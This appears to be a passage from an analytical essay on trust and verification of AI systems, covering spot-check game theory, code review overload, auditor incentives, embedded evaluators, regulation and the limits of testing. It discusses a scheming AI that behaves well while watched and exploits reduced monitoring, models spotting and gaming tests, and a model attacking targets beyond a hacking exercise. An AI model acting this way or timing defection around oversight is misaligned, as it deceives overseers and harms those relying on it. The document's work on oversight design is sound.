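Philosophers writing about trust between people tend to make a weaker claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that people who trust someone may still monitor them to reduce the risk, but suggests that past a certain threshold, more monitoring means less trust. Parents who call the babysitter once during the evening still trust her, but if they watch her on camera all night, they leave her no discretion and accept very little vulnerability. The social theorist Jon Elster went further. He described trust as deciding to deal with someone and then deciding not to monitor them, which makes "trust, but verify" close to a contradiction.

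In *Trust, but verify?*, Goeschl and Jarke (2014) tested how checking affects people's willingness to take a risk on someone. In their experiment, 152 people played a 12-round game in fixed pairs. In each round, an investor could take a safe sum or entrust money to their partner, who could then share the proceeds or keep them. Some investors automatically saw what their partner had done. Others had to request this information, either free of charge or for a fee equal to a third of what they gained when a partner shared.

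Investors took the risk about equally often in all three conditions. Those who could check for free did so every time, while those who had to pay checked only about half the time, mostly in the early rounds. Checking therefore didn't stop people from making themselves vulnerable. People also checked less when it cost more, so a fall in checking is good evidence of trust only if checking hasn't become harder or more expensive. A pharmacist who stops looking things up because the hospital has cut her staff may trust the software no more than before.

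### A game with a price on checking

Perret and colleagues extended a model that Han, Perret and Powers (2020) introduced in *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines*. Two players meet for *r* rounds on average, and in each round both choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns a reward *R*, set at 1, if both cooperate, and nothing if both defect. A player who defects while the other cooperates earns *T*, the temptation payoff, and the cooperator usually does badly. In one of Han and colleagues' examples, a sales chatbot cooperates by recommending products that suit the customer and defects by pushing expensive ones. The customer cooperates by continuing to use it.

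In most models of repeated games, players see each other's moves for free. Here a player has to pay a monitoring cost, *ε*, to learn whether the partner cooperated, just as the chatbot's customer would have to spend time researching rival products. This is a problem for tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates at first and then copies the partner's previous move, because the player has to pay *ε* in every round.

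The model adds a player who can learn to trust:

1. The truster starts by playing tit-for-tat and pays to check every round.
2. She counts the times her partner has cooperated and subtracts the times he has defected. When the result reaches a trust threshold, *θ*, she stops checking every round and simply cooperates.
3. After that, she makes a spot check in each round with probability *p*.
4. If a spot check reveals a defection, she goes back to tit-for-tat for the rest of the game.

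The model also includes an exploiter, who cooperates until the truster reaches her threshold and then defects in every round. Perret and colleagues compare the exploiter to a scheming AI system, which would behave well while its developers watched it closely and pursue other aims once they watched it less. The pretender in the hospital's choice between two models was an exploiter.

If *n* is the number of rounds left once the truster reaches her threshold (*r* − *θ*), the exploiter's average payoff per round against her is:

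[*θ*(1 − *ε*) + *T* × (1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ) / *p*] / *r*

The first term, *θ*(1 − *ε*), is what he earns while behaving well. Checking reduces his earnings in those rounds too, because in the model both players monitor each other. The expression (1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ) / *p* is the average number of rounds in which he can exploit her before she catches him or the game ends, and he earns *T* in each. After she catches him, she defects too, and he earns nothing more.

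### How rare spot checks can be

A worked example shows how much checking the truster can safely give up. The figures are not results from the paper; they come from putting *r* = 100, *θ* = 10, *ε* = 0.25 and *T* = 1.5 into its payoff formulas. Two tit-for-tat players, who check every round, earn 0.75 a round each. With trust, the payoffs are:

| Chance of a spot check in each round | Each of two trusting partners | Exploiter against a truster | Average number of rounds exploited, out of 90 |
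|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.953 | 0.225 | 10 |
| 1% | 0.973 | 0.968 | 60 |
| 0.5% | 0.974 | 1.164 | 73 |

An exploiter earns as much as an honest partner when the chance of a spot check is just under 1%. At 10% he earns far less, and at 0.5% he earns clearly more.

Honest partners gain very little by checking so rarely. Cutting checks from every round to one in ten raises their payoff from 0.75 to about 0.95, a gain equal to 90% of what they could save by not checking at all after the threshold. Cutting checks further, to one in 200, adds only about 0.02 and makes exploitation profitable. In this example, trust should replace most checking but not the last few per cent.

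A longer trial period is a poor substitute for spot checks. Suppose the truster waits for 50 good rounds instead of 10, and then checks 1% of the time. The exploiter still earns about 0.97 a round, but the 40 extra rounds of routine checks reduce honest partners' earnings to 0.87. The truster also has fewer rounds left to catch the exploiter, so the chance that she ever does falls from about 60% to 40%. She does get 50 rounds of good service first. But unlike the risk of a spot check, a good record can't deter someone who is building it in order to exploit it.

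### Where less checking helps cooperation

Perret and colleagues modelled whether trust would spread in a population of 100 players who tend to copy those who earn more. Each player used one of five strategies: truster, exploiter, tit-for-tat, always cooperate or always defect. In the main analysis, the game lasted 50 rounds on average, the trust threshold was 3 and trusters made spot checks a quarter of the time.

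Trust increased cooperation most when the temptation to defect was high. In the prisoner's dilemma, where a player earns more in any single round by defecting, tit-for-tat became rarer as checking reduced players' payoffs more. Trusters were the most common players when this reduction was intermediate. When it was very large, players who always defected became the most common, but there was still more cooperation than in a population without trusters and exploiters.

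Trust added little in the stag hunt, a game in which cooperating is best if the partner cooperates too. Trusters were still common, but once cooperation had started, players who always cooperated could do well without doing any checks.

These results assume that nobody defects by accident. When players sometimes made mistakes, trust also increased cooperation in the stag hunt. A tit-for-tat player retaliates after a single accidental defection, the partner may retaliate too, and the two can keep punishing each other for many rounds. A truster doesn't notice most accidents because she isn't checking, so cooperation continues. In the prisoner's dilemma, trust helped most when players made mistakes in about 2% to 3% of moves.

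The best amount of checking also depended on the temptation to defect. When Perret and colleagues cut the chance of a spot check from 25% to 4%, cooperation rose in the stag hunt but fell in the prisoner's dilemma. The paper doesn't show what rate players would settle on by themselves, because they fixed both the rate and the threshold. They also assumed that a player who has lost trust never regains it, which might make the model too harsh on partners who lapse once.

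### Where the model fails for AI

In this model, the truster loses at most a small amount from a defection and can carry on playing, but in a pharmacy one bad answer could kill a patient. Spot checks of past actions can stop a run of defections but can't undo the first one, so even a truster who checked every round would lose once before she reacted. With the values in the worked example, an agent would gain by exploiting her if one defection were worth more than about 68 rounds of honest cooperation. An AI agent with access to a hospital's bank account might well have such an opportunity. When nobody can reverse an action, people need to check it before it takes effect, however good the agent's record is.

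The earlier model somewhat supports treating important decisions differently. Han and colleagues found that trust-based strategies did best when interactions were of intermediate importance and the players met many times. One likely reason is that the burden of checking matters less as the stakes rise, so a player might as well check everything.

The model also treats each partner as a separate individual, but thousands of customers may use copies of the same AI system. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use one system and each spot-checks 1% of its answers. If every copy starts to defect in the same round, about ten hospitals will discover it immediately. If they warn the others, the exploitation can end at once, though there will already have been 1,000 defections. If they don't, each hospital will have to discover the problem alone, which took 60 rounds on average in the worked example.

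An update can make a model's track record irrelevant. If a developer replaces its model every 20 rounds and the truster restarts her trial each time, honest partners who spot-check 10% of the time will earn about 0.86 a round instead of 0.95. That removes nearly half of the savings from trust. If she doesn't restart the trial, she is trusting the new version because of what the old one did.

Han and colleagues assume that a player who pays enough for a check always learns what the partner really did. For AI, this is their most doubtful assumption. A trainee pharmacist might read a plausible wrong answer carefully and still approve it. Suppose that spot checks recognise only one defection in ten. A truster who checks 10% of the time will then catch an exploiter no sooner than if she made perfect checks 1% of the time. The exploiter will earn about 0.97 a round, while honest partners, who still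 pay for all those checks, will earn 0.95, so the table's safest rate of checking would no longer deter him.

Spot checks also have to be unpredictable. Goeschl and Jarke never told the partners in their experiment whether an investor had checked on them. An AI system that could tell when people were checking its work could defect whenever they weren't.

### When there is too much to check

AI can increase the work of checking simply by producing more to check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied this at a software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked the engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests. Pull requests are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before they are merged. The data cover 196,212 pull requests and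 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

The company reached its target in the tenth month, by which time AI had written about 90% of the changes. Pull requests had grown to 3.1 times their early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to deal with. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an automated reviewer examined rose from about 19% to 84%.

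Applying those percentages to the growth in volume gives a rough picture of what happened for every 100 changes the company used to make:

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Reviewed by no one | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed more code, but the number of changes merged without any human review rose about ninefold. Much of the additional human review was also superficial. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before.

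If trust is simply less monitoring, this company came to trust its code much more. But its reviewers also had twice as much work, and overload would explain the figures equally well. A truster in the model, by contrast, checks less because her partner has passed a trial. Late in the period, the company also chose to send some changes through automatic approval. The records are not enough to determine how much of the decline in human review came from confidence in the AI tools.

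The lighter review did no obvious damage. The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but weaker evidence that the code was sound, because developers reverse a change only when someone notices a fault, and fewer people were looking. He and colleagues warn that their measures miss undiscovered defects and hard-to-maintain code. They also studied only one company, which was enthusiastic about AI and did not limit spending on the tools, so results may differ elsewhere.

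They recommend that companies set targets for the coverage and depth of review as well as for output, and decide in advance which changes can go in without human review. This lets a company check most closely the changes that would do the most harm if wrong. Otherwise, the amount of checking will depend on how busy the reviewers are.

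## What institutions can deliver

Reviewers at a software company can at least inspect any code change they choose, but a hospital that buys an AI system usually has no right to read the developer's test records or question its engineers. Laws, contracts and professional bodies can give outsiders that right, and can penalize a developer that has lied.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage et al., 2020) groups the ways to back up a developer's claims into institutional, software and hardware mechanisms. Software mechanisms, such as audit trails, provide evidence about a particular system, and hardware mechanisms about the computers involved. Institutional mechanisms change people's incentives, let outsiders see what a company is doing and make someone answerable for it.

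Suppose the developer of a drug-interaction checker discovers a missing warning. If hiding a known fault carries a fine, the developer has a reason to report it. If it stays quiet, an inspector entitled to see its records may find the fault anyway. An injured patient can then sue, and the developer has to explain itself in court.

All four institutional mechanisms that the 2020 report recommended now exist in some form. Developers run red-team exercises, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. Some also pay bounties to outsiders who report flaws. Twitter held a contest in 2021 for people who could find bias in its image-cropping software, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since offered money for ways around their models' safeguards. The public AI Incident Database collects reports of accidents. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) checked the list of risks in *Frontier AI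 Auditing* against the database's 300 latest entries.

The remaining mechanism is third-party auditing. In 2020 Brundage and his co-authors wanted a task force to work out how to conduct and fund it. Brundage now heads the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on such audits, but who should pay for them is still unsettled.

### Who pays the auditor

In most industries, the company being audited chooses and pays its auditor. A strict auditor may therefore lose clients to a lenient one. Some of the best evidence of how much this matters comes from factories in Gujarat, India.

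Since 1996 many of Gujarat's most polluting plants have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Auditors needed certificates, could not audit the same plant for more than three years running, and could lose their certificates for filing a false report. But plants reported paying only about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were probably skipping measurements.

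Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system. They studied all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were eligible for this kind of audit, and randomly chose about half of them for the new system. It had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
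2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent engineers to repeat readings at plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in the air, but 59% of the engineers' readings were over it. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where an invented figure would pass without attracting attention.

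| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' particle readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly under the new one. So the improvement can't be due only to better auditors joining the new system.

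The plants also polluted less. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants. This fits how the regulator used its powers. It rarely threatened to close a plant that was slightly over a limit, but it issued closure warnings or cut off the electricity in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit. Honest reports seem to have reduced pollution where the plant had reason to fear the consequences.

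The researchers introduced the parts as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. But reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that this part had an effect of its own. Duflo and colleagues think each part depended on the others. Without repeat readings, auditors could have taken the higher fee and kept inventing figures, and a reputation for leniency would still have brought in business if auditors hadn't been assigned at random. They also warn that the engineers might have colluded with the auditors if the experiment had lasted longer than two years.

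### What carries over to AI

An evaluator that depends on a few AI developers for its income has much the same reason to please them as Gujarat's auditors had to please the plants. Duflo and colleagues believe this conflict of interest exists in every market for third-party audits. In every such market they knew of, the audited party hired the auditor. A central fund would be fairly easy to copy. Developers could pay a fixed levy to an independent body, which would choose and pay the auditors.

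Randomly assigning auditors would do less good in AI. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, but far fewer organisations can evaluate frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones). A new auditor would also need time to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest that longer assignments may be better in complex settings, such as financial auditing, and this probably applies to AI too.

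Repeat readings are the hardest part of the Gujarat approach to copy for AI. Gujarat had a numerical limit for particles, 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and a second engineer could measure the same chimney with the same kind of equipment. Some claims about AI can be checked in a similar way. If a developer reports that its model scored 80% on a test, another team can run the test again. But there is no standard instrument for measuring whether a model would help someone build a weapon, so two honest teams could use the same inadequate test and reach the same wrong conclusion.

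Gujarat's auditors knew how to measure pollution but often had a financial reason not to, a problem that better incentives solve. AI evaluators may not know how to find the truth even when they have every reason to report it. Better incentives can only encourage people to work on that problem.

### What an audit opinion covers

Even an honest audit can mislead readers who think it covered more than it did. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. For example, an auditor might correctly find that a company's public chatbot is well controlled, while a model with much wider permissions runs unexamined inside the company. Or the company might give the chatbot a new tool the week after the audit, so the report no longer describes the system customers use. A company may also protect its public service well but store its models where thieves can copy them and remove the safeguards.

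They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), so that readers can tell how much an audit rules out:

| Level | Length and access | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks; auditors query several versions of a model, read some internal documents and interview key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; anything the company hides | $300,000–$600,000 |
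| AAL-2, moderate | Months; auditors also get partial access to the model's internals, samples of training logs and interviews across the company | Undisclosed systems; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; auditors have full access to all models and may examine any part of the company | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
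| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams make surprise inspections and use tamper-evident records | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought only AAL-1 was achievable immediately. They expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year, and thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might be possible in 2027 if serious investment began soon. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain, but even several million dollars a year would be a small expense for one of the leading companies.

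Audits at the two lower levels can expose carelessness. An AAL-2 auditor, for example, repeats some of the company's own tests and can discover that it published only the flattering results. But auditors at both levels assume that the company isn't deliberately deceiving anyone, so their findings are much less useful to a hospital that suspects the company of lying than to one that thinks it is honest but possibly careless.

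The proposal also leaves the problem from Gujarat partly unsolved. Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the audited company to pay the auditor, but only from AAL-3 upwards. At AAL-2 they ask for weaker protections, such as auditors having other sources of income and waiting before they take a job with a company they have audited. They call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Still, the leading companies could meet the proposal's near-term goal, AAL-2, while paying their own auditors.

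Auditors need supervision too. In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article about a "giant loophole" in the White House's agreement with AI companies, Desai (2026) asks who audits the AI auditors. She runs a firm that sells AI assurance, so she has a commercial interest in the answer. Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit body, modelled on the one that oversees US accounting firms, that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Gujarat's regulator had a similar power under the old system, but it made little difference while nobody was repeating the auditors' readings.

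### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can cause serious harm while its developer is still using it internally. Testing a final version could not have prevented the July attack on Hugging Face, which happened earlier in development. The paper adds that much of the risk depends on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where a model runs. Apollo evaluates AI models and hopes to become an embedded evaluator itself, but its point about timing is correct regardless.

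In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. On 15 October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had started work on these terms. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.

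METR can publish its findings on risks and incidents without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, but METR may challenge them publicly as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content. This protection is valuable because readers will at least know that something is missing and that METR thinks it matters.

Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. Anthropic plans three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in this tier and is reviewing the part of Anthropic's August risk report about chemical and biological weapons. A favourable report from an evaluator in this tier is weaker evidence than one from METR, because readers can't know whether Anthropic would have let the evaluator publish an unfavourable one.

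METR's access goes well beyond AAL-1 in some respects, but the exclusions keep it below AAL-3, under which auditors may examine anything. The team's size is another limit. In comments collected by Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said that six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab. He argued that they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and would leave much unexamined. Six people can still deter misconduct if they choose where to look and the company can't predict their choices, as with the random spot checks in the trust game. But if they find nothing wrong in the parts they examine, they still learn little about the rest.

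An AI company can give outside evaluators office space more easily than it can make them independent. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. But its first embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consulting firm that it pays directly. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, the two companies have run a joint business group since a partnership announced in December 2025. Accenture is large enough that it may not depend on Anthropic's fees, but it still has a business relationship to protect. In an open letter, several evaluators argued that whoever assesses an AI company from the inside should do no other major business with it. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money, which would remove one source of pressure, though Anthropic would still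 decide which evaluators to let in.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, including METR and Apollo. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements don't provide the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase, so it may still keep that promise. Mowshowitz worries that OpenAI justified the agreements by citing only the White House accord, not Altman's stronger pledge.

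Both companies chose to allow these evaluations and negotiated the terms. Reuters reported that they had originally sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared that the findings would expose trade secrets. The fear is reasonable, since details of how a company trained a model may be useful to competitors as well as relevant to the model's risks. Anthropic later became more flexible. But when a company and an evaluator disagree about what can be published, no outside authority can settle the dispute.

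### Liability

Liability law makes a company pay for the harm it causes, which gives the company a reason to prevent that harm. Unlike auditing, it doesn't require anyone to inspect the company in advance. The company may also know better than any regulator which precautions would work.

Liability gives a company less reason to take precautions when victims can't always prove their case or the company can't pay for all the harm. Suppose a company can spend $3 million on a precaution that reduces the chance of a $1 billion accident from 1% to 0.5%. The precaution prevents $5 million of harm on average, so it is worth buying, and a company that would always have to pay for the whole accident has a financial reason to buy it. If victims could prove their case only half the time, the precaution would save the company just $2.5 million on average, and taking the risk would be cheaper. Taking the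 risk would also be cheaper if victims always won but the company had only $400 million to pay them with, because the average saving would be $2 million.

Liability therefore works only if victims can find out and prove what happened, and the company can afford to pay. AI makes proof harder. If a patient dies after a pharmacist relied on a chatbot, the court may need to know which version of the model answered, what the pharmacist asked and what warnings the developer had received. Good records can help, but the developer usually holds them. Compensation also can't reverse a death, and the worst accidents could cost more than any company can pay.

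Insurance can fill part of the gap, because an insurer that would have to pay for an accident has a reason to demand an audit before it sells a policy. But Brundage and colleagues note that insurers have asked governments to decide whether they may exclude AI risks from their policies. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly, and to require frontier developers to have explicit cover before they can win public contracts.

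An early version of SB 813, a bill introduced in California in 2025, would have let private auditing organisations approved by the state certify AI developers. A certified developer could have used its certificate as a defence in some lawsuits, which would have given companies a strong reason to seek certification. But victims could also have lost their claims because an auditor had wrongly certified the system that harmed them.

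A US federal task force is examining whether current liability laws can hold AI companies accountable, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, is separately investigating several of these companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. Baker Botts, a law firm, expects the FTC to compel executives to testify and companies to hand over documents, which an embedded evaluator who has to negotiate for access cannot do.

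### Licences, registration and powers to inspect

A licence lets a regulator stop a company before it harms anyone, because the company needs permission to operate and can lose it. Registration only requires the company to tell the authorities who it is and what it does, so that they know where to send questions or inspectors. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires frontier developers to register with the state.

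How well a licence protects the public depends on how well the regulator can tell safe applicants from dangerous ones. Regulators can examine a pilot because they know fairly well what a pilot has to be able to do. They have no comparable exam for a general-purpose model, which people may use for tasks its developer never considered. If the standard is vague, people may trust a licensed model that is unsafe.

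Governments can also license the auditors. AB 1405, another California bill introduced in 2025, proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency, which would also receive reports of misconduct. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* said that licensing AI auditors may not be practical because the methods and uses of AI vary widely, and suggested that a narrower licence for one specialism might work better. Licensing may also fail to prevent dishonest audits, since the auditors who invented readings under Gujarat's old system were all certified.

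For general-purpose models, the European Union has gone further than registration. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, the European Commission can demand documents from a developer. If these aren't enough, it can require access to the model and evaluate it, or appoint independent experts to do so. It can order a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, and can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could use these powers from August 2026.

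These powers deal with two weaknesses of the voluntary arrangements. The Commission can choose its own experts, and a developer that refuses access breaks the law. But the Commission still needs people who know what to ask for and how to test a frontier model. Such people are scarce, and many work for the companies it regulates or for the evaluators those companies already use.

### Trustworthiness and acceptable risk

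The AI Act also raises a question about what regulators are certifying. In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI Act* (2024), Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued that EU policy confuses trustworthiness with acceptable risk. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. The EU wants people to trust AI, and says that it will achieve this by making AI trustworthy.
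2. In practice, the Act sorts AI systems by risk and allows a risky system if it meets certain requirements.
3. The Act therefore treats a system as trustworthy when experts and officials judge its remaining risks acceptable.
4. But people's trust also depends on other things, such as their experience of the institution that uses the system.
5. Therefore, a system can meet the Act's requirements without gaining, or fully deserving, people's trust.

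A review of research on trust in the public sector's use of AI concluded that the EU had too simple an idea of trust. People who already distrust a benefits office may still distrust its software after an expert has approved it. Others may trust an approved system more than it deserves.

Part of this criticism is about whether the policy will make people trust AI, which O'Neill considers a poor aim anyway. The more serious criticism is that acceptable risk isn't the same as trustworthiness. Whether a risk is acceptable depends on who is judging it, and the officials who accept it may not be the people it would harm. Those people may never have had a say.

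The sponsored drug-interaction checker shows the difference. An assessment that counted only harm to patients would find its risks acceptable, despite the hidden sponsor.

Still, there is a good practical case for the EU's approach. Trustworthiness comes in degrees, but a regulator has to decide whether a company may sell a product. Driving examiners make a similar simplification. They certify that someone drives well enough to be on the road, not that they are a considerate person, and this makes other drivers safer. The Act also covers more than physical danger, since its requirements for high-risk systems include human oversight, record-keeping and information for users. Tropmann-Frick and colleagues found that the Act's binding provisions hardly use the word "trustworthiness".

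The EU's use of "trustworthy" is therefore defensible if the word means "meets the legal minimum for this use", but people may wrongly take it to mean more. A system that barely meets the requirements and one that far exceeds them can legally carry the same mark, and the mark doesn't show whether the company would admit a fault.

### Promises a company can rewrite

A public commitment requires less of the state than a law does. A company announces what it will do, and outsiders can then check whether it does. A promise can be useful even without penalties, because it gives employees and journalists an agreed standard for criticising the company. But it has to be specific enough for people to tell when the company has broken it, and the company has to lose something by breaking it.

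The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, is a commitment of this kind. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says it is one page long. The companies agreed to have internal controls on their models, an internal team to check those controls, outside auditors and an independent board committee. Baker Botts notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, though President Trump called it "morally binding".

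According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies said on 3 December that they would hire an external auditor by the end of the year and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also "aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by then.

The dates make the accord more useful, because anyone can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor. But each company will hire its own, as in the old system in Gujarat, and could keep this promise by choosing a lenient auditor and giving it very little access.

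A company can weaken a demanding promise after making it, as Anthropic did with its Responsible Scaling Policy. In the original 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to pausing the development of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause whenever safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

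Anthropic had a serious argument for a change like this. If one careful company stops while its competitors continue, less careful developers may build equally dangerous models anyway. But that was also true in 2023. The promise was valuable mainly because it was supposed to hold when it became hard to keep, and competition is one of the main things that would make it hard.

Anthropic published its new policy, so people could see what had changed and criticise it. The new version relies on published risk reports, and outsiders such as METR have reviewed several of them. An outside review of a report is easier to verify than a promise about a future emergency. But describing a risk in a report doesn't reduce it the way a pause would have.

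If a company can rewrite a commitment whenever it likes, the commitment is more like a statement of its current intentions. This is still useful evidence, because companies often do what they intend, and they may lose staff or customers over an embarrassing change. A hospital deciding whether to rely on a developer for the next five years would need more. The developer could make the promise part of its contract with the hospital, or give an independent body the power to veto changes. It could also promise a year's notice before weakening the promise, which would give the hospital time to find another supplier. Each of these would make it harder for the developer to abandon the promise just when it mattered.

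### What honest auditors can still miss

An institution can punish a false claim, but it can't know more than the available tests reveal. Suppose 100 models have a dangerous ability and the best test detects it in 40 of them. Lenient auditors who want to keep their clients might report only 10. A reform like Gujarat's could persuade them to report all 40. The other 60 models would still pass, even though the auditors reported their results honestly.

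Stricter penalties wouldn't help the auditors find those 60. If regulators punished auditors for dangers that no existing test could reveal, careful auditors might even leave the business. A court could order a developer to hand over all its records, but they might not mention a danger the developer didn't know about either.

Institutions can still improve the tests indirectly by funding research, rewarding people who find new flaws and requiring companies to share what they learn from accidents. Brundage and colleagues want governments, companies and philanthropists to fund work on the methods that AAL-3 and AAL-4 would need. Until those methods exist, an honest auditor has to report which tests they used and which dangers those tests could have missed.

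## What engineering can deliver

Auditors depend on four main kinds of methods that engineers give them. Engineers can test an AI system, prove mathematical facts about it, look inside it while it works, or use cryptography and special hardware to show which system is running. A hospital considering buying a drug-interaction checker could use all four, and each would support a different claim.

### What clean tests can show

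Suppose the hospital asks the checker 3,000 questions and it gets every one right. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* right answers in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So after *n* trials without a failure, the hospital can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/*n*, or 1 in 1,000 in this case. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

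For the hospital's 3,000 questions, the limit is 0.1%. If people use the checker ten million times a day, it could still fail up to 10,000 times daily:

| Trials without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures a day at ten million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | Up to 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Up to 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | Up to 100 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | Up to 1 |

The true number may be much lower than these upper limits. But it would take millions of trials to show by testing alone that a widely used system almost never fails. The trials must also be independent, because the hospital would learn little about other drugs from three thousand rewordings of one question about aspirin.

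Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its staff's past coding tasks with the model and used an automated monitor to check its responses for misconduct. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports no flags at the highest severity level, which covers actions that seem to be part of a larger misaligned plan. By the rule of three, the rate of such flags on similar tasks is probably below 1 in 18,000.

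That limit applies to flagged cases, and a monitor can miss some misconduct. If it caught only half of the serious cases, the limit on actual misconduct would double to about 1 in 9,000. The limit also applies only to tasks like the ones OpenAI replayed, so it would be a poor guide to how Astra behaves in a pharmacy.

Small changes in test conditions can greatly change the failure rate that testers measure. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, put Astra through simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention internet access, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When they ruled it out more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. A tester who used only the second set of instructions would have reported a failure rate about one-thirtieth as high.

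### When a model recognises a test

The rule of three assumes that the tests resemble real use. Evaluation awareness can make that assumption false even when the questions are realistic, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would in real use.

Suppose a model always behaves well when it detects a test, and it detects that 2,000 of the hospital's 3,000 questions are tests. Only the other 1,000 answers are evidence of how it behaves the rest of the time, so the upper limit on its failure rate rises from 0.1% to 0.3%. If it detects all 3,000, the hospital can't put any upper limit on that rate. The hospital usually won't know how many the model detected.

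In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI ran tests for misconduct, such as lying and sabotage, on o3, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. During one stage of training, the share of runs in which its reasoning mentioned such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although that stage included no training on tests of this kind. OpenAI said in March 2026 that awareness of being tested had affected how often the finished model misbehaved.

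Newer models are better at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 records of AI conversations and tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models which were which. Given one record of each kind, a model would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model did best in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families. But the researchers asked the models directly, and a model that can spot a test when asked may not consider the question otherwise.

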